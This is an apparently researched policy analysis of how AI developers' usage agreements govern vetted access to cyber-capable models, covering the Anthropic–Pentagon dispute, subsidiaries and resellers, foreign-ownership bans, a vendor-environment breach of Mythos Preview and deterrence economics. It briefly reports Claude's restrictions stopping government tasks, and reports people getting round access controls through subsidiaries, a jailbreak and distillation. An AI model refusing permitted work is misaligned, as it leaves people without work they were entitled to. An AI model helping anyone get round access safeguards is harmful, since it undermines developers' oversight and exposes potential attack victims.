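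Anthropic negotiates terms more individually with each government customer. Its Usage Policy lets it tailor use restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. By January 2026, the version for the US Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned two uses, and those bans led to the most serious public dispute yet over an AI developer's usage terms.

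### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The two banned uses were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In fall 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

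Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The Department held that the military, not a vendor, decides how to use lawful tools. It objected in particular to a suggestion that it could call Anthropic in real time to ask for an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Department, argued that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

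On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company. The Department made the label official on March 3 under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in separate courts.

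The restrictions were weak in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, and it couldn't change a deployed model or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a journalist. Most of the other controls in a vetted program were missing, so compliance depended almost entirely on the Department keeping its word.

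Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against it for public criticism, denied it due process and misapplied a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She thought the government's conduct undermined its case. The day after the formal label, a senior official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, the model Anthropic reserved for vetted customers. But Lin's ruling doesn't require the Department to accept Anthropic's terms. The Department can still choose another vendor and lawfully end its contracts.

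The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had exclusive jurisdiction over the second statute. In April, it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. By then, the Department had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). On September 25, the court upheld the label 2–1.

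*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found ample support for the Department's view that continuing to use Claude posed a security risk. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

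The judges disagreed most about the meaning of "supply chain risk". The statute covers people who "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that this doesn't require bad intent. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

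If Henderson is right about the consequences, the ruling makes it risky for a developer to enforce its terms against the Pentagon. Even with a valid contract and clear proof of a breach, a developer that enforced the restriction could help the government justify excluding it from military supply chains. The developer might be able to bear losing the Pentagon as a customer, but losing the contractors that also sell to the Pentagon could cost it much more. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that the full set of government actions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The majority might answer that a company can avoid this risk by not selling to the military, since the Department could hardly depend on a product it never had.

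The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. Lin's ruling blocks Hegseth's wider boycott and the agency orders she found unlawful, while the D.C. Circuit's leaves the label in force under the second statute. The government had appealed Lin's earlier preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, according to Mealey's *Department Of War Appeals Injunction Over Anthropic Supply Chain Designation* (2026).

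On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

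## Who is bound when access passes through subsidiaries, contractors and resellers?

A usage agreement binds the company that accepted it, which may not be the company whose staff use the model or the one with the money. Large businesses are usually groups of separate companies, and many hire contractors or buy software through a reseller. Each of these arrangements can leave a developer with no contract claim against the people who use the model.

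### A subsidiary that can't pay

Suppose a security company in Chicago has 200 testers and $80 million in assets. It forms a subsidiary with one director and $10,000 in the bank. The subsidiary applies for Red Team Access, and Anthropic approves it. The parent's testers then use the subsidiary's logins, and one of them commits the payroll break-in.

Anthropic spends $150,000 investigating. It should win a claim against the subsidiary fairly easily, because Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. If the subsidiary paid $50,000 in fees over the past year, the liability cap limits the claim to $50,000, of which the subsidiary can pay only $10,000.

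The parent owes nothing under the subsidiary's contract because it never agreed to the terms, and under the doctrine of privity a contract binds only its parties. It also isn't liable for the subsidiary's debts, because the law treats each company as a separate person even if one owns all the other's shares and chose its only director.

The terms require "Customer and its Users" to follow the Usage Policy, and they define users as the customer's customers and end users, which probably includes the parent's testers. Anthropic can therefore suspend the account for what the testers do, and the subsidiary's indemnity covers their misuse. But the testers and the parent didn't promise anything, because the clause is only the subsidiary's promise about how other people will behave.

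### When the parent has to pay

Anthropic could argue that the subsidiary signed as the parent's *agent*. If the parent authorized the subsidiary to contract on its behalf, the parent is normally a party to the contract, even if Anthropic had never heard of it. Owning the subsidiary and sharing directors with it isn't enough to prove that authorization. Anthropic would need evidence such as an email telling the director to get access for the parent's testers. The facts here are unusually good for Anthropic because the subsidiary has no testers of its own and bought a service that only the parent used.

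A parent is also liable for what it does itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government sought cleanup costs from the parent of a company that had owned a polluted chemical plant. The Supreme Court held that the parent wasn't liable merely because it owned and controlled the subsidiary, but could be if it ran the plant's pollution work itself. The Court pointed to a manager who handled the plant's environmental problems while employed only by the parent. The Chicago testers are in a similar position. But direct participation supports claims for wrongs such as computer misuse, not breach of contract. The parent would also argue that a tester's private revenge wasn't the company's act.

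The best-known route is *piercing the corporate veil*, in which a court ignores the separation between a company and its owner. California courts generally require both that the companies be so closely mixed that they aren't really separate and that treating them as separate would lead to an unjust result. A company's inability to pay a debt isn't normally enough, because that is true of every insolvent company.

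*Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Robert Thompson, 1991) analyzed about 1,600 US cases and found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them. The rate was 37% where the shareholder was another company, and courts never pierced the veil of a publicly held company with many shareholders. *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (John Matheson, 2009) examined only claims against parent companies and found a lower rate, about 21% of 360 cases.

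Even 21% may sound high for something lawyers call rare, because these percentages cover only cases in which somebody thought the argument worth making and a court wrote a decision. Most creditors of failed subsidiaries never try. The odds for a typical unpaid developer are therefore probably lower than the percentages suggest.

Thompson's results on dishonesty are more encouraging for developers. Courts pierced the veil in about 92% of the cases where they found misrepresentation. Some judges may have stressed the misrepresentation because they had already decided to pierce, so the figure probably overstates its effect. Developers still have reason to ask on the application form who employs each named tester and who owns the applicant. If the subsidiary falsely claimed the Chicago testers as its own employees, Anthropic would have a much better case than if it had never asked.

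A *guarantee* avoids most of these arguments. The parent signs a promise to pay whatever the subsidiary owes, and the developer can sue the parent directly on that promise. Banks and landlords routinely ask for one when a borrower or tenant is a new company with no assets. Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's cyber addendum requires one.

Under section 2819 of California's Civil Code, a guarantor can be released if the creditor changes the original obligation without the guarantor's consent. Anthropic can change its commercial terms by posting an update, so a parent company acting as guarantor could argue that an update released it. Guarantors can waive this protection in advance, and a developer should require them to do so. The guarantee should also cover the subsidiary's debts without the 12-month cap, or the Chicago parent would owe only $50,000.

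Requiring a parent company's guarantee from every applicant would be excessive, because a bank's main operating company can pay its own debts and an independent researcher has no parent. A developer could require one only from subsidiaries with few assets, or let the parent apply instead.

### Approval for one organization

Developers mostly try to prevent the Chicago arrangement by limiting who may use the access. OpenAI's cyber addendum limits use to the customer's own personnel, which probably excludes a parent's employees unless the subsidiary has formally borrowed them. In Anthropic's cyber program, approval doesn't carry over to a customer's other organizations. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm is supposed to apply for itself, which gives Anthropic a chance to check the firm and a contract with it.

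The boundary of an "organization" here follows accounts, though, which may not match legal entities. A company's Claude account and its Console account count as two organizations, and each needs its own application. An approved organization can also link further cloud accounts without a new application. Setup verifies that someone administers the cloud account, but the help page has no rule that the account must belong to the same company. A group could therefore link an account that a sister company pays for, perhaps without noticing that this extends access to another company. In the upper tiers, the rule limiting access to the named team would still forbid the sister company's staff from using that access.

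The contract is also hard to transfer. Under section M.4 of Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer can't assign its rights without Anthropic's written consent, and any attempt to do so is void. The Chicago subsidiary therefore couldn't sell its approved status to a competitor, though its parent could sell the subsidiary.

### Ownership by companies in unsupported regions

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using its products if their ownership subjects them to control from places where it doesn't offer those products, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that this includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. The rule applies wherever the customer operates and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran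 and North Korea*, also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud service.

The rule therefore has two parts, a general test of control and a numerical example. The number is easier to apply, but it leaves some doubt about chains of companies. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a testing firm in Munich. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36% of the testing firm, which is below the limit. But the Beijing company can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the testing firm's other shareholders.

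US sanctions have a similar rule for companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned people, and the Treasury Department applies it one level at a time. Under that method, the Munich firm would count as majority-owned. Anthropic didn't specify a method in its announcement, but the general test would very likely cover the firm anyway because Beijing controls it in practice.

Anthropic's numerical example is harder to apply to joint ventures. It requires more than 50% ownership, so it doesn't cover a venture owned half by a Chinese company and half by a German one. If three Chinese companies each own 20%, the example applies only if Anthropic adds their stakes together, which the plural "companies" suggests it does.

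A minority owner can also have control. Suppose a Shenzhen investor owns 30% of the Munich firm, but the investor's shares carry extra votes and let it appoint most of the directors. The general test should cover this. If the investor can only veto large purchases, the firm has a decent argument that nobody in China controls it. The announcement doesn't define control, so a court might read the term narrowly, especially if Anthropic wanted damages. Anthropic could suspend the firm on a reasonable belief that it is controlled from China, without first settling the question.

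A test based on headquarters covers some companies that a test based on place of incorporation would miss. Alibaba's listed company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are in Hangzhou, so the rule covers its subsidiaries. However, a company can move its headquarters. If a startup relocates from Beijing to Singapore and keeps the same founders and engineers, Anthropic would again have to rely on the general test.

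### A new owner after approval

The rule is weakest when ownership changes after approval. Suppose Anthropic approves the Munich firm in March, and a Shenzhen company buys 70% of its shares in September. The ban on assignment doesn't apply, because the customer is still the same legal entity. Section M.4 doesn't mention a change of control.

Whether a merger counts as an assignment can be less clear. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that a buyer hadn't triggered a ban on assignment by merging a temporary subsidiary into the target company, which survived. A federal court in California had taken a stricter view in *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), but that case involved a copyright license, so it would be less persuasive for access to a model whose developer may own no relevant copyright.

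Anthropic would instead rely on the ownership rule. Its commercial terms incorporate its policy on supported regions, so it can suspend the Munich firm as soon as it reasonably believes the firm has come under Chinese control. But a change of control can be hard to detect. Germany publishes lists of shareholders for many private companies, but Delaware doesn't, and an owner several levels up may not appear in any public register. The public help page for Anthropic's program doesn't mention a duty to report a new owner, though the terms in the portal might.

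OpenAI's cyber customers have to report changes to their application answers. A sale of a customer's shares might not change any of those answers, because the company name, contact person and planned use could all stay the same.

A clause could close most of this gap by requiring notice on the day of any change of control and pausing access until the developer has checked the new owner. Buyers and sellers usually want to keep a deal secret until they sign it, so requiring notice much earlier would meet more resistance. Even with same-day notice, the Shenzhen buyer would still own the exploits the Munich firm had already produced and saved.

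### What happened with Chinese subsidiaries

Something similar to the Chicago example has already happened with ordinary Claude access. In July 2026, the Financial Times found that Chinese companies had used Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds. Ant gave employees corporate accounts that they reached through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban*.

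These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law. Anthropic responded by working to detect and ban such users, in part by checking their computers' time zones, but it didn't announce any claim against a parent company. The reports don't suggest that anyone reached a vetted program this way, and Anthropic collects a company's registration number before approving it for cyber work. But that number identifies the subsidiary, so a Singapore company with a genuine local business could pass the check and still let colleagues in China use its logins.

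Other developers have set different limits. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both companies confirmed they supply AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms it accuses of ties to China's military, but the sales are legal. OpenAI had suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users in June, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. A group that Anthropic excludes may therefore be able to buy a comparable public model from another developer.

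Governments can restrict people who never signed an agreement. The US export directive that led Anthropic to pause Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig urged clients to check whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could reach the models indirectly, such as through internal software that sends them requests. A contract could cover the same people only by making the customer responsible for their actions.

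### Cloud platforms and resellers

When a customer gets a model through another company, the developer needs a way to keep its own claim against that customer. The simplest is to contract directly with the customer. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic itself sells Claude, and anyone who uses it accepts Anthropic's terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, but AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models itself. The Claude terms on that page date from August 18, 2025, a few weeks before the ownership rule, but they incorporate the supported regions policy, so Anthropic can presumably apply the rule to Bedrock customers too.

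When a US government agency buys through the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic's terms are a direct agreement between Anthropic and the agency. Customers of outside platforms that run on Claude can join the cyber program only by opening an account in Anthropic's own portal and applying there.

Anthropic also excludes some resellers. A customer whose Google Cloud billing goes through a prohibited reseller can't accept the terms or turn Claude on, according to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*. Blocking access is more reliable than relying on a promise, since the customer never gets the model.

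Section 2 of Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum contains a flow-down clause for resellers whose customers haven't accepted Google's own terms. The reseller's contract with such a customer must impose obligations equivalent to the addendum's and give Google and its affiliates enforceable third-party rights. If a reseller supplies a hospital under such a contract, Google can enforce those terms against the hospital even though the two never signed a contract with each other.

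These rights are narrow because they match Google's rights under the addendum, which mainly let it store and review prompts. They would help Google if the hospital objected to that review, but they probably wouldn't support a claim for damages over a break-in. Such a claim would require the reseller to have also passed on Google's acceptable use policy and liability terms.

The addendum gives no such rights to the model's developer, so if the model is Claude, Anthropic can't use Google's clause against the hospital. Anthropic might argue that the reseller's contract was also meant to benefit it, but a clause that names Google and its affiliates suggests that nobody else was meant to have that right. Anthropic therefore depends on the hospital having accepted Anthropic's own terms.

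| How the customer gets the model | Who can enforce terms against the customer |
|---|---|
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic, plus AWS under its service terms |
| Google's advanced models, through a reseller | The reseller, plus Google under its third-party rights |
| Claude, through an unauthorized relay service | Usually only the relay service, which has little reason to |

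The last row covers services that pass a user's requests through somebody else's Claude account. Anthropic's terms ban reselling access without its approval or helping others to do so. That gives Anthropic a claim against the account holder, but probably no contract claim against the service's users. The account holder may be a shell company, as Anthropic alleged when it accused MiniMax of running a reseller.

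Third-party rights also depend on local law. US courts generally enforce them if the contract grants them clearly, and England has had a statute on the subject since 1999. Ireland has no such general statute, so a flow-down clause in an Irish reseller's contract could leave Google without a direct claim. A short agreement between the end customer and the developer would avoid this problem and protect the developer's rights if a reseller used the wrong template.

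### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, outsiders from a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without going through any customer. They were still using the model when Bloomberg reported the story two weeks after the launch, and they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The company had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The environment was separate from the systems that paying customers use, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*.

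The vendor presumably had a contract with Anthropic. At least one member of the group worked for a contractor, but accounts differ on the relationship. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a third-party contractor for Anthropic, while The Next Web described an employee of such a contractor. An employee would probably owe the employer a duty of confidentiality but might have promised Anthropic nothing. Nothing public suggests that the other members had signed anything with either company.

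The vetted customers' usage agreements were therefore almost irrelevant, because the group would still have had the model even if Apple and JPMorganChase had kept every promise. Anthropic might have a claim against the vendor for poor security or for failing to supervise its staff. It would need computer-misuse law to pursue the outsiders, and that claim looks reasonable because Anthropic had closed the model to them from the start.

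The group's members reportedly said they acted out of curiosity and didn't use the model for cyberattacks, which is only somewhat reassuring because it is their own account. As of early December, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any findings from its investigation. Outsiders don't know how many people got in, when their access ended, or whether the vendor or its employee faced any consequences.

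More leaks seem likely. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and that each new member of the program made a leak more likely. Even if his estimate is too high, most of those people would have been employees or contractors who had never seen the agreement.

Developers could require vendors to accept the same limits as vetted customers, including a list of named users and a duty to report suspected misuse immediately. They could also ask each tester to accept a one-page agreement before getting a login. This would take Anthropic little work because it limits the number of users in its upper tiers. The developer would then have a direct contract with each tester and could seek a court order against them personally, though few testers could pay much in damages.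 Testers would also find it harder to claim that nobody had explained the rules.

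## Do the terms deter capable bad actors?

Terms deter misuse only if the person considering it expects to lose more than they would gain. On plausible estimates of those losses and gains, the current terms probably discourage solvent companies from being careless and make some employees hesitate. They probably have almost no effect on a well-funded criminal or a state-backed group.

### The basic calculation

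Suppose someone would gain *g* from misuse, has a probability *p* of getting caught, and would lose *L* if caught. Misuse is a bad bet if *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. With a gain of $50,000 and a 20% chance of getting caught, for example, the loss has to exceed $250,000.

*L* is what the person would actually lose, including access, clients and wages. It may be much less than a court would award. If an attacker could do the same job with a public model, *g* is only the time or money that vetted access saves.

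The table applies the calculation to four actors, using made-up figures. The figures leave out prison, which the actors risk whether or not anyone signed a usage agreement.

| Actor | Gain from misuse | Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless but solvent company | $100,000 | 10% | $3 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| Rogue employee | $60,000 | 40% | $200,000 | $80,000 | Narrowly |
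| Criminal front company | $3 million | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 | No |
| State-backed group | $20 million | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | No |

The careless company saves $100,000 by skipping log reviews and background checks. In its case, the 10% is the chance that someone misuses its access and the developer traces the misuse back to the company. Even if that chance were 4%, the company's expected loss would be $120,000, which is more than it saves. The terms should deter this company if its managers consider the risk at all.

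In this version of the example, the payroll tester is a rogue employee who could sell the stolen data for $60,000 but would lose $200,000, mostly in wages, if caught. If the tester thinks the chance of getting caught is 40%, the expected loss is $80,000, which is more than the data would sell for. At 25%, the expected loss falls to $50,000 and the attack looks worthwhile. The agreement matters here mainly because it gives the firm a reason to read its logs.

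The front company is a testing firm that criminals set up to get access for a ransomware attack. If the developer catches it, the criminals lose $50,000 in the bank and the $150,000 it would cost to build another front. Even if they were certain to get caught after collecting the ransom, they would lose $200,000 and keep $3 million. To change that result, somebody has to stop the attack before the victim pays or arrest the people behind it.

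A state-backed group's gain is hard to estimate in dollars, but it could be enormous. A US official said that Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during a test (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A vulnerability still has to be exploited, but a foreign intelligence service would surely pay more than $500,000 for a list of such flaws. The group's government is also unlikely to hand over its own hackers.

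### Why larger awards don't help

The front company would behave the same way whether a court could award $4 million or $400 million against it, because it can't pay either. This is the *judgment-proof problem*, which the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and engage in risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

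In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. A developer needs different tools for each. Better logs can help identify a tester who hides, but they don't help the developer collect damages from a front company with no money.

Shavell's model also bears on which liability rule developers should write into their terms. OpenAI's cyber addendum imposes strict liability, which makes the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials, however careful the customer was. Under a negligence rule, a customer that took proper precautions would owe nothing. Shavell showed that a party with limited assets may take proper care under that rule when it wouldn't under strict liability.

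Suppose a small testing firm has $500,000 in assets and could cause $10 million of harm. Good controls cost $12,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of harm from 3% to 1%. Under strict liability, the controls save the firm 2% of $500,000, or $10,000 a year, so it skips them. Under a negligence rule, the controls remove its liability and save it 3% of $500,000, or $15,000 a year, so it pays for them. The controls benefit society under either rule because they prevent an expected $200,000 of harm a year.

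The drawback is that victims of a careful firm would get nothing from it. A developer could keep strict liability for banks and other large customers, and promise not to pursue small firms that can prove they followed a short list of precautions.

### Certainty and severity

Offenders seem to respond more to the certainty of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in *Deterrence* from several reviews of the research, including his own from 2013. This differs from the simple calculation, in which doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the loss.

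Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. The law reduced arrests in that group by about 20%, but the prison costs probably far exceeded the benefit. In a randomized trial, however, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. Nagin concludes from that trial that the consequence has to hurt but needn't be draconian.

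These studies cover individuals and mostly ordinary crime. A company with lawyers may weigh a $3 million indemnity more carefully than a teenager would a prison sentence. The polluting factories in Gujarat are a closer comparison, and they cut emissions once their auditors had reason to report truthfully. The evidence therefore probably applies to companies, though nobody has tested whether it applies to vetted customers.

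If it does carry over, a developer with $1 million to spend on enforcement should hire people to review flagged sessions before it pays lawyers to draft a harsher damages clause. It should also suspend access quickly, though researchers disagree about how much speed matters. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) ranks speed behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin notes that few researchers have studied speed and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, except for fines.

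Speed also matters because suspension can interrupt a front company in the middle of an attack, even if the threat of suspension never worried its owners. Criminologists distinguish deterrence from *incapacitation*, which means physically preventing more crimes, usually by locking someone up. Suspension incapacitates a customer, at least with respect to that developer's models.

Nagin also thinks the informal consequences of arrest, such as lost standing and the disapproval of friends, may be far worse than the legal penalty. A testing firm also depends on its reputation, because banks and hospitals won't hire a firm that attacked someone. But developers haven't used this to deter misuse. As far as the public knows, they have never removed a vetted customer for misuse, so a dishonest tester has little reason to think it happens. A developer could publish how many customers it removed each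 quarter and why. It wouldn't have to name them, and the reports would cost very little.

### The case for the terms

The best argument for the terms is that they give companies a reason to police their own staff. A bank's managers may notice that a tester has been angry since losing a promotion, but Anthropic can't. Shavell notes more generally that extending liability to a party that has assets and can control the wrongdoer will indirectly reduce the risk. A clause that makes the company responsible for its users extends liability in this way. The evidence that companies in vetted programs respond by policing their staff is only indirect, because no developer has published figures on how customers' controls changed after they signed.

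Supporters can also argue that the terms make it harder to lie when applying. A signature alone won't stop a liar, but the required evidence, such as a year-old business registration and two certified testers, costs money, and requiring a named person to sign adds risk. The lack of distillation attempts against Anthropic's vetted models is fairly good evidence that checking applicants works, but it is little evidence of whether their promises do.

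The terms also justify a fast cut-off. This claim needs the least evidence because it follows from the wording.

Finally, the agreement may help prosecutors. Someone who has signed an agreement that bans unauthorized testing would struggle to claim they thought it was allowed. A false application could also be a crime itself. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a painting contractor that lied to win public work, even though the government hadn't proved that it meant to cause a financial loss. By that reasoning, a front company that pays its bills could still commit fraud by lying on its application. But federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and courts might not count access to a model as property. No prosecutor appears to have brought such a case against a vetted customer.

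### The case against

Anyone who would misuse vetted access to a model to break into a hospital's network already risks years in prison. If that risk doesn't stop them, a contract claim is unlikely to. This is the most serious objection to the terms as a deterrent, and it applies to front companies, state-backed groups and probably most rogue employees.

In one sentence of its application form, OpenAI states that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, but that the checks, combined with other safeguards, "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm". The sentence isn't much evidence for or against the checks, because no security measure prevents all misuse and the form gives no figures for the reduction.

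The behavior of known offenders is better evidence. Anthropic's bans didn't stop the distillation campaigns, and the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment had apparently never accepted a vetted customer's terms. Both episodes suggest that determined people go around agreements, but don't show how many others the agreements discouraged, because people who decide not to attack leave no record.

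Deterrence may also weaken with time. Once rival developers sell similar models without vetting, a suspended customer can switch to one of those. Attackers will then gain less from vetted access, but honest firms will also have less reason to fear losing it. The careless company in the table would still be bound by its indemnity, so the threat of suspension would weaken sooner than the threat of liability.

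### What honest customers pay

Every condition in a usage agreement binds the people who intend to keep it. The clearest example is the confidentiality terms in Project Glasswing.

When Glasswing launched on April 7, 2026, its agreements restricted what partners could reveal. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the partners had wanted these restrictions. They sought assurances before sharing sensitive findings, and they worried that attackers would target them if their participation became known. Anthropic said there was never a separate nondisclosure agreement, only protections in the agreements under which it supplied the model.

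Limits on sharing findings were a problem because many organizations run the same software. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and smaller banks depended on partners like it to tell them about flaws in shared systems, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Representative Josh Gottheimer made the same point about hospitals and utilities in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent risks.

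In the week before May 18, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. Partners may now share these with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers or the press, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms.

By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's first update on the project. If a partner hospital found one in a billing product that 300 hospitals use, the terms might have stopped it from warning the other 299 during those five weeks.

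But secrecy also protected those hospitals. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched at launch, according to a letter to the White House's cyber office that Rep. Latta's office published. Telling 299 hospitals about an unpatched flaw means telling thousands of people, and one of them may tell an attacker. That is why security researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. The terms evidently didn't block every fix, since Mozilla released patches on April 21 for 271 Firefox flaws it had found while testing the model.

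No public report seems to identify an attack that an earlier warning would have prevented, so nobody can say whether the restriction did more harm than good. It would have been better to start with a narrower clause that kept partners' names secret but let them warn anyone running the affected software. Gottheimer also asked OpenAI to allow sharing in its program, and the addendum OpenAI was using by August permits responsible disclosure.

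Some honest customers lose capability instead. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in that tier, so an independent researcher who passes the identity check gets nothing extra on these models. Other customers can lose access even if they keep to the agreement. The export controls that led Anthropic to pause Mythos 5 in June followed a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), according to *Mythos stories* (Masnick and Gellis, 2026). Two weeks passed before the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some partners again, CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported.

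The ordinary cost of compliance is probably acceptable. If 2,000 customers each spent $20,000 a year, the total would be $40 million, so the terms would have to prevent about one very large attack a year to justify the cost. Much of that money would go to security keys and background checks, which also protect the customers.

### Deposits and compulsory insurance

A developer could require a deposit, or a bond from a financial company, that the customer forfeits after serious misuse. A deposit gives a small firm something to lose, and the developer doesn't have to sue to collect the money. OpenAI's cyber addendum requires neither a deposit nor a bond.

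A deposit works for careless small firms. A testing company with $30,000 in the bank might ignore a $3 million indemnity, but its owners would watch their staff closely if they had $250,000 at stake. The same deposit would not deter the front company in the table. With a 30% chance of getting caught and $3 million to gain, the criminals would have to stand to lose $10 million in total before they were deterred. That would require a deposit of about $9.8 million, which almost no honest testing firm could pay.

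Economic theory supports a modest asset requirement. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined rules that let people take up a risky activity only if they have enough assets. Such a rule keeps out some people who would cause more harm than good, but it also excludes poorer people whose work is worth the risk. He found that the best requirement is always lower than the harm a person could cause.

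Deposits also create a conflict of interest, because a developer that keeps the money has a reason to find a breach. An arbitrator or another neutral party should decide when a customer forfeits the deposit. The amount would have to be reasonable, as with liquidated damages, or a court could refuse to enforce the forfeiture.

Insurance would cost an honest firm less upfront. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the person pays a $5,000 premium, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

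Insurance makes customers more careful if the insurer can check their precautions and charges careful customers less. If the insurer can't check, customers may become careless because they risk less of their own money. An insurer could easily check that a testing firm uses security keys and managed devices, but it would struggle to check that testers stay within each client's authorization letter. A large deductible would help, because the firm would still pay the first part of any loss.

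Compulsory insurance would mostly help victims of a careless firm or a rogue employee. It generally wouldn't pay for an attack that the firm's owners planned. It would have the small benefit that a front company would have to fool an underwriter as well as the developer.

### A shared list of banned customers

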